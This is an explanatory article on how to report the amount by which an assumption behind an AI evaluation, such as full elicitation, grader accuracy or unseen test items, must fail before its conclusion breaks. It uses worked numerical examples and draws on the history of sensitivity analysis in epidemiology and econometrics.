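# Reporting how wrong an assumption must be before an AI evaluation's conclusion fails

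## What a confidence interval leaves out

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, scores its answers, and draws a conclusion that other people will act on, such as that one model programs better than another, or that a new model is not yet good enough at designing pathogens to need special safeguards. A careful evaluator also reports a margin of error, which accounts for chance in which tasks were included but not for flaws in the test itself, such as unclear instructions. Statisticians deal with such flaws through sensitivity analysis. The evaluator supposes that an assumption behind the result is wrong by a stated amount, and looks for the smallest amount that would overturn the conclusion.

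### Two kinds of error in one test

Take a model that a developer is about to release. An evaluator puts 400 questions on a dangerous subject to it, and it answers 240 of them correctly, or 60%. The developer decided beforehand that a model at 70% or above needs extra safeguards, so the evaluator reports that this one lies below the threshold. (The case is a made-up one.)

The 60% is an *estimate*, computed from data, of the share of all questions of this kind that the model would get right, which nobody can observe directly. "The model is below the threshold" is the *conclusion*, a yes-or-no statement. An error of several points in the estimate can make the conclusion false if the true share is higher than the estimate, but not if it is lower.

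Some of the gap between estimate and truth comes from the draw of questions. Another 400 would have held a few more that the model knows, or a few fewer. Statisticians call this *sampling error*, and they can work out its typical size from the data alone. Score each answer 1 or 0. If the model gets a share *p* of such questions right, one answer has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent answers has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of that is the standard error:

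$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{400}} = 0.0245$$

or 2.45 percentage points. An average of several hundred answers falls within 1.96 standard errors of its long-run value about 95% of the time, so the usual 95% confidence interval extends 4.8 points either side of the estimate, from 55.2% to 64.8%. The guarantee belongs to the procedure: if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise with fresh questions from the same source, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the long-run score. The threshold sits about four standard errors above the estimate, so bad luck with the questions is not a serious worry.

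Suppose someone is still worried and tests the model on 4,000 questions, and it gets 60% again. With ten times as many questions, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √10 to 0.77 points, and the interval narrows to about 58.5% to 61.5%. The threshold is now almost thirteen standard errors away.

But suppose also that the evaluator prompted the model badly. The instructions were vague and left the model no room to work through a problem step by step, and a competent user would have got 72% from the same model. The conclusion is then wrong whether the test has 400 questions or 4,000, and neither interval could have revealed this, because both tests used the same bad prompt for every question. Evaluators call the 12-point shortfall an elicitation gap.

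This kind of error is called *bias*, and it pushes the estimate in the same direction no matter how many questions the evaluator adds. It comes from *misspecification*, which means that an assumption linking the evaluation's data to its conclusion is false. Here, the assumption was that the model scored as high on the test as it could.

The typical total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error, which comes to 12.2 points with 400 questions and 12.0 with 4,000. Using ten times as many questions therefore reduces the error by only a fifth of a point. The 95% guarantee also fails for the figure that matters to the evaluator. If that figure is 72%, an interval from 400 badly prompted answers will include it fewer than one time in 500. An interval from 4,000 will practically never include it, because the interval is narrower but still centered near the same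 wrong score.

The same problem can arise with accurate records, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows for self-driving cars. California's historical rules required companies that tested on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system gave up control. The companies chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so the number of disengagements per mile reflects the roads as well as the software. Even with accurate counts over any number of miles, ranking the companies by this rate would rest on the unstated assumption that they all drove under comparable conditions.

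### Three responses to a doubtful assumption

An evaluator can test a suspect prompt by writing a better one, putting 50 new questions to the model, and seeing whether the score changes. If it jumps to 85%, the assumption is false and the evaluation needs to be redone. A small change is harder to interpret. With 50 questions, the new score has a standard error of more than six points, and a conventional significance test at the 5% level would miss a real 12-point gain more than half the time. A result of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't rule out an error large enough to matter. More questions would fix this, but they wouldn't show how the model would score with a prompt nobody thought to try.

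Another response is to rerun the analysis under a few alternative assumptions and see whether the conclusion survives. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, guidance for authors of medical studies, describes sensitivity analysis in roughly these terms. Its example is a study of contraceptive pills with a hole in the data: the researchers lacked sufficient information on 38 of 148 patients who had died, against only 15 of 437 who were alive. They assumed that the missing patients had used the pill at the same rate as the others in their group, and then tried two extremes, one in which all the missing users took second-generation pills and one in which they all took third-generation pills. Extremes are a good choice where they exist, since a result that holds at both ends will normally hold in between. (The rate of pill use among the missing was still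 a guess, and the researchers held it fixed.)

The choice of prompt has no such useful bounds. In the worst case, the model has a hidden ability to answer every question, which would make any conclusion of the form "below 70%" false. So the evaluator might try three prompts and get 60%, 62% and 65%. These scores all fit the conclusion, but a reader still can't tell whether a fourth prompt would have produced 72%.

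The remaining response is to work backward from the conclusion. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2019) reverses the usual order of work by fixing the conclusion first and then looking for the weakest assumptions under which the data still support it. *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (Rosenbaum, 2012) defines sensitivity analysis as finding how much bias would have to be present to alter a study's qualitative conclusions. For the made-up model, the answer is the number of points of hidden score that would overturn the conclusion. That number is somewhat less than the 10 points between the estimate and the threshold, because sampling error already takes up part of that gap.

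The other two responses don't show how wrong the assumption must be before the conclusion fails. A test checks whether the assumption holds, but most assumptions don't hold exactly. For example, no prompt is perfect. Reruns show the conclusion under only a few chosen alternatives. If two people disagree about how well the evaluator prompted the model, they can use that threshold to at least see whether their disagreement affects the conclusion. The threshold isn't evidence that the prompting was good or bad, so testing is still necessary.

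The calculation can be very easy. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, need only a published confidence interval. They take the end of the interval nearest to "no effect" and ask what else could have produced a difference that large. In one of their cases, a 1987 study found that pregnant women with a medium caffeine intake were 2.3 times as likely as abstainers to have a baby of low birth weight, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.2. Because the near end is 1.1, any unrecorded difference between the two groups that raised the risk by a tenth would be enough to remove the evidence of an effect. The researchers had not recorded cocaine use, for example. A later randomized trial, which switched some coffee drinkers to decaffeinated, found no effect on birth weight.

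A small number does not always make a conclusion weak. Zhang and Small compare the caffeine study with one of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier. Of these, 31% reported persistent low mood, against 10% of a matched comparison group, and the end of the interval nearest zero was a difference of 6 percentage points. The researchers had included only crashes for which the driver was not responsible. Such crashes happen to people more or less at random, so it is harder than in the caffeine study to think of a prior difference between the groups that would account for even 6 points.

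### Where the idea came from

The method grew out of the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. By the late 1950s, several studies had found far more lung cancer among cigarette smokers than among non-smokers, but nobody could run a randomized experiment to establish why. R. A. Fisher, an eminent statistician and a smoker himself, proposed that some genetic factor might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) recounts that Fisher found differing smoking habits in 51% of fraternal twin pairs but only 24% of identical pairs, which suggests that genes influence smoking.

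Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in 1959, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (reprinted 2009), by working out how strong such a factor would have to be, rather than trying to prove that none existed. Suppose smoking is harmless and some hormone X causes the extra cancers. If smokers have nine times the cancer risk of non-smokers, then hormone X must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. People without the hormone also get lung cancer, and that background risk adds the same amount to both groups, which pulls the ratio between them towards one. Say that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers produce the hormone, and that it multiplies the risk by ten. Smokers then have (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) = 9.1 / 1.9, or 4.8 times the risk, well short of nine. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, gives the general rule that the factor's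 link to the exposure and its link to the outcome must each be at least as strong as the association they are supposed to explain.

Fisher never answered, according to Schield. Decades later, geneticists found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer directly, as he had predicted. Zhang and Small report that, at a given level of smoking, two copies of the variant multiply the odds of lung cancer by about 1.7. That effect is far too weak to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

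Even a large estimated effect can come from an unmeasured difference between groups. Linus Pauling mistakenly trusted such an effect in 1976, when he and Ewan Cameron compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The first group lived about 160 days longer, with a confidence interval from 100 to 220 days. Zhang and Small describe an unmeasured difference that could account for 100 days, though one that large might seem unlikely. The study had not adjusted for the stage of the disease, and doctors had apparently declared the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier in their illness. Randomized trials later found no benefit. The smoking case was stronger partly because, as *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out, Cornfield's group had also examined the rival explanations that could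 be checked, including age, sex, urban residence and diagnostic practice.

Cornfield's inequality leaves out sampling error. In 1987 Paul Rosenbaum published a version that includes it, and Lin, Fogarty and Xu (2026), in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies*, apply it to a large smoking study from 1964 that paired each smoker with a non-smoker of similar age, background and health. In 122 pairs exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. With no hidden bias and no effect of smoking, either man in each pair would be equally likely to be the one who died. Rosenbaum lets two matched men differ in their odds of being the smoker by a factor of up to Γ (gamma), so that the chance of the dead man being the smoker can be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ), and then raises Γ until the result could plausibly be due to chance, which happens at Γ = 5.6.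 At that value, if smoking were harmless, the smoker would be the one who died in up to 103.5 of the 122 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, which puts 110 at the edge of the conventional 5% limit. Without sampling error, Γ would have to reach 110/12, or 9.2, to explain the result.

Econometricians arrived at the same idea by studying what can be learned from data when an assumption is weakened. The data are then usually consistent with a range of values for the quantity of interest, rather than a single value, and the range widens as the assumption gets weaker. At some point the range includes values that contradict the conclusion. Masten and Poirier credit Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski with naming this the "identification breakdown point" in 1995, a different concept from the older "breakdown point" in robust statistics. Beyond this point, on Masten and Poirier's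 account, the evidence is inconclusive, but the conclusion isn't refuted. For example, a model that scored 60% under a poor prompt may well still be below 70%, but the evaluator can no longer conclude this from the test.

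## Stating the conclusion and the assumption that could fail

To work backward from a conclusion, the evaluator needs to state it definitely enough that it could be false, and to identify an assumption that can fail by a measurable amount. That amount is the misspecification magnitude, *M*. The smallest *M* at which the conclusion no longer holds is the breakdown magnitude, *M\**.

Many evaluations end in conclusions too vague for anyone to say what would make them fail. "The model has strong legal skills", for example, is compatible with almost any result. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends rewriting such claims until an observation could contradict them. Reynolds's example replaces "legal capability transfers to practice" with the claim that, after lawyers at one firm have checked a research tool's memos by a set procedure, fewer than 3% of those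 on termination clauses in Ontario will contain a serious defect. Lin and colleagues add that evaluators should write the claim before turning to the available data. Otherwise they can easily treat a count of crashes as a measure of risk without knowing how many miles the cars drove.

### Four kinds of conclusion

Most conclusions of AI evaluations are of four kinds: a score is above or below a threshold, one model scores higher than another, a model holds a certain rank, or a difference is statistically significant. The same results can support all four, but each has its own *M\**.

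Model A is the made-up model that got 60% on 400 questions. Model B got 52% and model C got 57%, each on 400 other questions from the same source. Suppose only A's score is biased.

| Conclusion | Bias in A's score that overturns it |
|---|---|
| A is below the 70% threshold | 10 points too low |
| A scores higher than B | 8 points too high |
| A ranks first of the three | 3 points too high |
| A's lead over B is statistically significant | 1.1 points too high |

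The first three rows ignore sampling error. A model ranks first only if it beats every rival, so *M\** for the rank depends on the closest rival, which may be only a fraction of a point behind on a crowded leaderboard. *M\** in the last row is small because the difference between two scores has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a lead must be about 6.9 points to be significant at the 5% level. If A's score is 2 points too high, A is still better than B, but the evaluator can no longer rule out luck with the questions at that level. An evaluator who claims a significant lead and reports "*M\** is 8 points" has therefore given the error that would erase the lead, when the reader probably wanted the error that would make it insignificant.

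Statisticians who study whether a finding depends on a few data points also begin by defining the conclusion. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) estimates the smallest share of a sample whose removal would change a study's conclusion. In an Oregon study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance program, removing less than 1% of the data could reverse the sign of the effect on some health outcomes. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same measure to studies of gene activity and calculates it separately for each change that would matter, such as a reversed sign or a loss of statistical significance.

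In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) count how many observations someone would have to alter to move an estimate by a chosen amount. The classical breakdown point in robust statistics is the share of bad data that could push an estimate to any value, but a conclusion can fail with much less bad data. Moving A from 60% to 70% requires altering 40 of 400 marks, or a tenth of the data.

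### Reaching zero and reversing the sign

If the magnitude is in score points, A's lead over B has to shrink to zero before it can turn into a deficit. This doesn't hold for every magnitude. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, found that with one of the most popular measures in economics, a much smaller failure of the assumption can reverse an effect than can bring it to zero.

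Regression estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding other recorded variables fixed. The economist Emily Oster proposed δ (delta) as a measure of the threat that unrecorded variables pose to such an estimate. Economists usually read δ as the strength of selection on unrecorded variables relative to selection on recorded ones. They calculate the δ that would make the effect zero, and treat the result as robust if that δ is larger than 1.

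Masten and Poirier discuss a study of 229 German towns and cities, which found that more people joined the Nazi Party in places with more clubs and associations per resident. A δ of only 0.586 is enough to reverse the sign of this relationship, even though reducing it to zero takes a δ of −32, which looks like overwhelming robustness.

This can happen because a single value of δ can be consistent with up to three effect sizes. These are the solutions of a cubic equation, and all of them fit the data equally well. For the German towns, the original estimate was 0.17. As δ rises from zero, the solution that starts at 0.17 stays positive. At δ = 0.586 a separate negative solution appears, so the possible effects now include negative values without ever having included zero. At δ = 1 the solutions are 1.89 and −0.09.

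Masten and Poirier prove that with this method, the δ needed for a reversal is never above 1, so no finding would count as safe from reversal by the usual cutoff. This happens because the method allows an extreme case in which the unrecorded variable accounts for nearly all the variation in the factor under study that the recorded variables leave unexplained. The regression can then barely separate the factor's effect from the unrecorded variable's, so the estimated effect can be very large in either direction while δ stays close to 1.

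Researchers can rule out such cases by also assuming that the bias isn't implausibly large. For the German towns, capping the bias at twice the original estimate raises the reversal point only from 0.586 to 0.676. Under a different assumption about how much of the outcome all the variables could jointly explain, the same cap raises it from 0.953 to 2.83. A cap can therefore restore a finding of robustness, but researchers have to justify the cap they choose.

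Among 29 regressions from leading economics journals that passed the usual test, the median δ for explaining the effect away was 2.46, while the median for reversing it was 1.21, even with the bias capped at ten times the original estimate. At least one published article described the δ for explaining the effect away as the amount needed to reverse the sign.

An AI evaluator can avoid this problem by computing *M\** for the conclusion as written and checking every failure up to a given size, rather than only failures of exactly that size. Changing the measure can also help. Masten and Poirier note two alternatives to δ for which the two breakdown points are equal.

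### Turning an assumption into a number

A good magnitude is zero when the assumption holds exactly and grows as the failure gets worse. Huang and Neri (2026) construct one in *Beyond Validity* for studies of monetary policy. These studies often use a stand-in variable for unexpected policy changes and assume that it reflects no other economic shocks. Huang and Neri let other shocks contaminate the stand-in to a chosen degree, so the usual assumption is the case of zero contamination. Oster's δ meets this standard less well, because it equals 1 whether the unrecorded variable is ten times or one tenth as strongly related to both the factor and the outcome as the recorded one.

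Score points are the simplest unit for AI evaluations, since most conclusions are about scores. But they don't show what caused the error, and people who know the cause often measure it in another unit. Someone who has checked a grader's work, for example, knows its error rate. If the grader passes 5% of wrong answers, that adds 2 points to the score of a model with 160 wrong answers out of 400, and 4 points to the score of a model with 320. For questions that leaked into a model's training data, a better unit is the share of the test that leaked. If a tenth of the questions leaked, the score is at most 10 points too high, and it is that high only if the model would otherwise have failed all of them.

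For quantities such as time, a multiplicative factor is more natural. Lau (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, considers how to measure sensitivity to the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much people value the future relative to the present. Economists often fix this number by convention, though estimates in one study that Lau cites range from 0.357 for mayonnaise to 0.999 for peanut butter. Lau offers three measures, which are the effect of a one-unit change in the fixed number, the percentage effect of a 1% change, and a mixture of the two. The percentage is easier to read here because a one-unit change means little for a number that cannot exceed 1.

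The same choice between adding and multiplying affects how we estimate a failure's effect on another model. Suppose, as before, that the bad prompt lowered A's score by 12 points, which is one sixth of its true 72%. A second model that scored 30% with the same prompt would have a true score of 42% if it also lost 12 points, or 36% if it also lost one sixth of its true score.

When a conclusion compares two models, errors that affect both partly cancel. If the prompt lowered A's and B's scores by the same number of points, A's lead is unchanged. If it lowered them by the same proportion, the lead changes in size but not in sign. For "A scores higher than B", *M* should therefore measure how differently the assumption fails for the two models, but for "A is below 70%", it should measure the whole error in A's score, even if other models share that error.

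The evaluator also has to decide which way the assumption can fail. A bad prompt can make A score below its true ability, so it can overturn "A is below the threshold" but not "A is above it". Leaked questions have the opposite effect because they inflate the score. Grading errors can go either way, and in a comparison they can raise one score while lowering the other. If A's score may be too high and B's too low, each by up to *M* points, A's 8-point lead could disappear at *M* = 4.

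The table lists five assumptions that AI evaluations commonly make and gives a workable way to measure how wrong each one is. The *time horizon* in the last row is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

| Assumption | Magnitude (*M*) | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| The grading is accurate | Share of wrong answers marked right, and share of right answers marked wrong | Up if the grader accepts plausible mistakes; down if it rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
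| The tasks represent real use | Difference in score, in points, between the test tasks and the tasks in use | Up if the test tasks are tidier than real ones |
| The model was fully elicited | Elicitation gap, in score points | Down |
| The test items were unseen in training | Share of items the model had seen, with the gain in score on those items | Up |
| The human task times are right | Factor by which recorded times differ from true ones | Up if the people timed were slower than a skilled worker; down if they were faster |

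Two of these magnitudes each need two numbers. Grader error needs the rate at which wrong answers are accepted and the rate at which correct answers are rejected, because the two errors can cancel in the average while individual answers are still misjudged. Leakage needs the share of items leaked and how much the model gained from seeing them. The share alone gives only the worst case, since a model may have seen a question and learned nothing from it.

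### Assumptions without a natural magnitude

Lin and colleagues note that several crash reports for automated cars in the United States may describe the same crash. The share of duplicates is an obvious measure of how wrong it is to assume that each report describes a different crash. But a company that concludes its cars are safe also assumes that reported crashes are a good measure of safety. That assumption is harder to put a number on, because it isn't clear what it would mean for it to be wrong by 10%.

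Benchmarks have the same problem when they measure one ability and people cite them as evidence of another. Reynolds describes a hypothetical model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a legal research tool. Both figures could be accurate even if a fifth of the finished memos omit a court decision that settles the matter, because neither study measured omissions.

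The second row of the table doesn't cover this case, because it applies when evaluators could score the real tasks in the same way as the test tasks, so that the gap between them is a number of points. Here the outcome has changed from correct answers to defective memos, and ten points of benchmark accuracy don't correspond to any fixed number of defects. The worry is plausible. Reynolds cites an evaluation of commercial legal research tools that were sold as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements). It found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for products from two large vendors.

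Many descriptions fit the same test results. A model that reasons well about law would be expected to score high, but so would a model that can only answer questions about a text in front of it. These explanations differ in kind, and neither changes gradually into the other. Sometimes the measured trait is even the opposite of the claimed one. Reynolds reports a study that ranked language models by their answers to psychological questionnaires designed for people. For sexism and racism, the ranking was the opposite of the one based on how the models behaved in matched tasks, although the questionnaires gave moderately consistent results.

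The correlation between the benchmark and the real outcome would work as a magnitude if evaluators had measured both for many systems. A single system provides only one benchmark score, which is not enough to compute a correlation.

Other assumptions can be quantified even though it looks as if they can't. Suppose lawyers catch 90% of defects on average, but the highest-scoring systems mostly make errors of omission, which are harder to spot. An evaluator who applies the 90% to the best system will be too optimistic. The size of the error is how many percentage points that system's catch rate falls below the average.

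When no number is available, Reynolds proposes splitting a broad claim into narrow ones and marking each as supported, defeated or unresolved, under a rule fixed before the results come in. Reynolds opposes using an overall score for how well the evidence supports the broad claim instead. In a hypothetical example, a law firm tests its research tool on 200 real requests of each type and tolerates serious defects in up to 3% of checked memos. For termination clauses, 1 memo in 200 is defective and the upper confidence bound is 2.35%, so the claim is supported. When the firm plants irrelevant cases in the search results, 2 memos are defective and the bound is 3.11%, so that claim is unresolved. For questions about notice periods, 18 memos are defective, and the claim is defeated.

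The firm also doesn't know whether the benchmark predicted any of this, but it no longer needs to, because it measured the outcome it cared about directly. That is often the best way to deal with an assumption that nobody can quantify. Where a direct test is impossible or too dangerous, the evaluator can still narrow the conclusion. For model A, the evaluator would report an *M\** in score points for "the model would answer fewer than 70% of such questions correctly". The evaluator would list the broader claim that the model couldn't help anyone make a pathogen as unresolved, along with the evidence that would bear on it, such as a trial in which people attempt a harmless version of the work with and without the model.

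## Computing the magnitude at which a finding fails

Model A scored 60% on 400 questions, and the conclusion is that it is below the 70% threshold. To find *M\**, the evaluator supposes that the score is wrong by up to *M* points, calculates the highest plausible true score, and increases *M* until that score reaches 70%.

### One score and one possible bias

Suppose the prompt cost the model at most *M* points. The true score is then at most *M* points above what the model would get with this prompt over an endless supply of questions. Nobody knows that long-run score either, but an average of 400 answers falls more than 1.645 standard errors below its long-run value only 5% of the time. So the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true score is no higher than

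$$\text{upper limit} = \text{estimate} + M + 1.645 \times SE$$

The usual interval uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. "A is below 70%" is wrong only if the true value of A is 70% or higher, so the evaluator can put the whole 5% at the upper end, provided the conclusion was fixed before the results came in.

Setting the upper limit to 70% and solving for *M* gives

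$$M^* = 70 - 60 - 1.645 \times 2.45 = 5.97$$

The conclusion therefore survives any elicitation gap of less than about 6.0 points. Here is the same calculation for tests of other sizes, assuming the model gets 60% each time:

| Questions | Standard error (points) | *M\** (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.90 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 2.45 | 6.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.77 | 8.7 |
| 40,000 | 0.24 | 9.6 |

More questions bring *M\** closer to 10 points but never past it, because a bias of 10 points would put the true score at the threshold even with no sampling error. Increasing the number of questions from 400 to 4,000 raises *M\** by 2.7 points, and increasing it again to 40,000 adds only 0.9.

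When the allowance for bias is much larger than the standard error, sampling error hardly matters. In *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data* (2026), the allowance is 42 to 45 times the standard error, so none of the conclusions depends on whether the multiplier is 1.645 or 1.96.

### When the error can go either way

Because a grader's mistakes can push a score up or down, an evaluator may want to report a range rather than a limit. The obvious way is to extend the usual interval by *M* at each end, so it runs from *M* plus 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to the same distance above. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) uses an interval of this form. This interval is safe but longer than necessary, because a score can't be *M* points too high and *M* points too low at the same time.

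Suppose *M* is 5 points and model A's score really is 5 points too low. The long interval extends 9.8 points either side of the estimate. It misses the true score at the upper end if the random choice of questions lowers model A's score by a further 4.8 points or more, which happens 2.5% of the time. It misses at the lower end only if the choice of questions raises the score by more than 14.8 points, or six standard errors, which practically never happens. The interval therefore contains the true score 97.5% of the time, although the evaluator only asked for 95%.

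Armstrong and Kolesár (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models*, remove the excess. Their *bias-aware interval* is

$$\text{estimate} \pm cv(t) \times SE, \qquad t = \frac{\text{worst-case bias}}{SE}$$

where the worst-case bias is the largest error that misspecification of magnitude *M* can cause in the estimate. For a single score with *M* in score points, it is simply *M*. The critical value *cv*(*t*) is the 95% quantile of |*N*(*t*, 1)|. In other words, take a normal variable with mean *t* and standard deviation 1, ignore its sign, and find the number that it stays below 95% of the time. That number is the *L* that solves

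$$\Phi(L - t) - \Phi(-L - t) = 0.95$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Most statistical software can find it as the square root of the 95% quantile of a noncentral chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and noncentrality *t*².

| Worst-case bias in standard errors (*t*) | Bias-aware critical value | Adding the bias to 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
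| 0 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.46 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 3.64 | 3.96 |

The formula uses a bias of exactly *M*, but the interval is also valid for every smaller bias. The interval is like a window of fixed width over a bell curve. It catches most of the curve when centered and less the further it slides to either side, so coverage is lowest at the largest bias. *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019) gives a short proof based on this reasoning. *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016) traces the construction to 1994 work by the statistician David Donoho.

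Once *t* is above about 1.5, the critical value is *t* + 1.645 to three decimal places. The two-sided interval then ends where the one-sided limit does, so *M\** for "A is below 70%" is again 6.0 points. Extending the usual interval by *M* at both ends would give 5.2 points.

The difference is larger for A's 8-point lead over B, which is only 2.29 standard errors. Zou and Ding (2026), in *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, give an equation for the breakdown magnitude of a pooled result from several studies. For a single estimate it becomes

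$$\Phi\left(z - \frac{M^*}{SE}\right) - \Phi\left(-z - \frac{M^*}{SE}\right) = 0.95$$

where *z* is the distance from the estimate to the value that would overturn the conclusion, in standard errors. If *z* is 1.96 or less, the conclusion fails without any bias and *M\** is zero. For A's lead, the solution is 2.2 points. The earlier figure of 1.1 points came from subtracting a bias from the lead and then applying the usual two-sided test, which is equivalent to adding *M* to both ends of the usual interval. The bias-aware interval thus doubles the error that a claim of a significant lead can withstand, with the same data and the same 95% guarantee.

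The equation needs only the ratio of *M\** to the standard error, but reporting that ratio can mislead. In one example, Zou and Ding pooled 15 trials of conventional antidepressants and 8 of psychedelic-assisted therapy, and calculated how much bias would make patients' improvement on a depression scale no longer significant. The bias required is 20.5 times a typical trial's standard error for the antidepressants and 5.7 times for the psychedelics, so the antidepressant finding looks almost four times as robust. In points on the scale, the two figures are 12.8 and 10.2. Most of the apparent difference arises because the antidepressant trials had smaller standard errors. Points are usually easier to work with when judging whether a bias is plausible.

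### Giving less weight to the doubtful grades

So far the estimate has stayed the same while the interval around it grew. An evaluator with more than one source of data can also change the estimate by relying less on the source that may be wrong.

Suppose that a model has written answers too long to mark automatically. Human experts grade a small sample, and their average has a standard error of 5 points and no bias. A judge, meaning an AI model that grades another model's outputs, grades a separate and much larger sample. Its average has a standard error of only 1 point, but could be off by up to *M* points in either direction. (How judges go wrong is a subject in itself, and here a single number stands in for it.)

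The evaluator combines the two averages, with weight *w* on the judge and 1 − *w* on the humans. The combined estimate has

$$\text{worst-case bias} = wM, \qquad SE = \sqrt{w^2 \times 1^2 + (1-w)^2 \times 5^2}$$

*Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators* (2025) analyzes mixtures of this kind, in which the bias is proportional to the weight on the biased source. Putting less weight on the judge reduces bias but increases sampling error, and the best weight minimizes the length of the bias-aware interval.

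If the judge has no bias, the best weights are the usual ones, proportional to one over the squared standard error. The judge gets 25/26 of the weight, or 0.96, and the interval extends 1.9 points either side of the estimate, compared with 9.8 points for human grades alone. The table shows what happens as the evaluator allows for more bias.

| *M* (points) | Best weight on the judge | Half-width with the best weight | Half-width with the usual weight of 0.96 |
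|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 9.5 | 20.8 |

Reweighting makes almost no difference when *M* is small, but it matters at *M* = 10, where the usual weights give a half-width of 11.2 points and the best weights give 8.7. When *M* is above 8.5, the usual weights give a wider interval than discarding the judge's grades would. Even a judge that may be wrong by 10 points is still worth including, at a weight of about a fifth.

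The best weight on the judge drops quickly as *M* rises from 5 to 10, but the evaluator doesn't need to find it exactly. At *M* = 8, any weight between 0.3 and 0.5 gives a half-width of about 8.2 points.

Reweighting also increases *M\**. Suppose both the humans and the judge give the model 62%, and the conclusion is again that the model is below 70%. The human grades alone can't support this, since their interval reaches 71.8%. With the usual weights on the combined grades, the conclusion holds until *M* reaches 6.6 points. If the evaluator chooses the best weight for each *M*, it holds until *M* reaches 7.6 points.

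A different approach uses the same estimate for every *M*. In *Introducing the b-value*, Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026) study how to combine an unbiased but imprecise estimate with a precise one that may be biased, such as a small randomized trial with a large observational study. They point out that with the usual weights the interval grows without limit as *M* grows. Their preferred estimate starts at the unbiased one and moves toward the other as the usual weights would, but only up to a cap. In the grading example, any disagreement beyond about 10 points, which is 1.96 standard errors of the difference between the two averages, has no further effect. If the judge's average were 30 points above the humans', the usual weights would put the combined score 29 points above the human average, and the capped version would put it 9.6 points above.

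With the cap, the interval stops growing once *M* is large enough. Lin, Bickel and Ding prefer the capped estimate to the common practice of testing whether the two sources disagree and dropping the doubtful one if they do. That practice works well when the bias is very large, because the test will detect it, but its typical error is much higher when the bias is moderate. They recommend reporting the breakdown magnitude of the capped estimate, which they call the *b-value* and measure in standard errors of the unbiased source.

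### The general method

Most statistical estimates are more complicated than a weighted average of two numbers, but Armstrong and Kolesár's method treats them in much the same way. It starts from *moment conditions*, equations in which certain averages equal zero if the assumptions are right. In the grading example, the two conditions are that the average difference between the human grades and the true score is zero, and that the same is true of the judge's grades. Because there are two conditions and only one unknown, the evaluator can choose how much to rely on each condition.

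Write *g*(θ) for the list of these averages, where θ stands for the unknown quantities and θ₀ for their true values. The usual theory assumes that *g*(θ₀) = 0. Armstrong and Kolesár assume instead that

$$g(\theta_0) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad c \in \mathcal{C}(M)$$

Here *n* is the sample size, *c* lists how far off each condition is, and 𝒞(*M*) is the set of failures that the evaluator allows at magnitude *M*. In the grading example, the humans' entry in *c* is always zero, and the judge's entry can be any number that amounts to at most *M* points when divided by √*n*. If several conditions were doubtful, the evaluator would also have to decide whether they can all fail at once.

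The next ingredient is the *sensitivity*, a list of numbers *k* that gives the change in the estimate when each condition is off by one unit. For the combined grades, *k* is just the pair of weights, 1 − *w* and *w*. To get the bias from a particular failure *c*, multiply each entry of *k* by the matching entry of *c* and add up the results, which mathematicians write as *k′c*. The worst-case bias comes from the most damaging failure in the set:

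$$\text{worst-case bias} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sup_{c \in \mathcal{C}(M)} |k'c|$$

("Sup", for supremum, is the largest value that the expression can reach or approach.) In the grading example, the supremum is *wM*, as before. The standard error also depends on *k*. It is the square root of *k′*Σ*k*/*n*, where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the conditions. The bias-aware interval requires only these two numbers.

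The procedure then has three steps:

1. Estimate the model in the usual way, as if every assumption held. This gives an initial estimate, the variances in Σ, and the rate at which each condition changes with θ.
2. Work out which sensitivities give the smallest variance for each level of worst-case bias. Then, for each *M*, pick the one that gives the shortest bias-aware interval.
3. For each *M*, correct the initial estimate so that it has the chosen sensitivity, and compute the interval around the corrected estimate.

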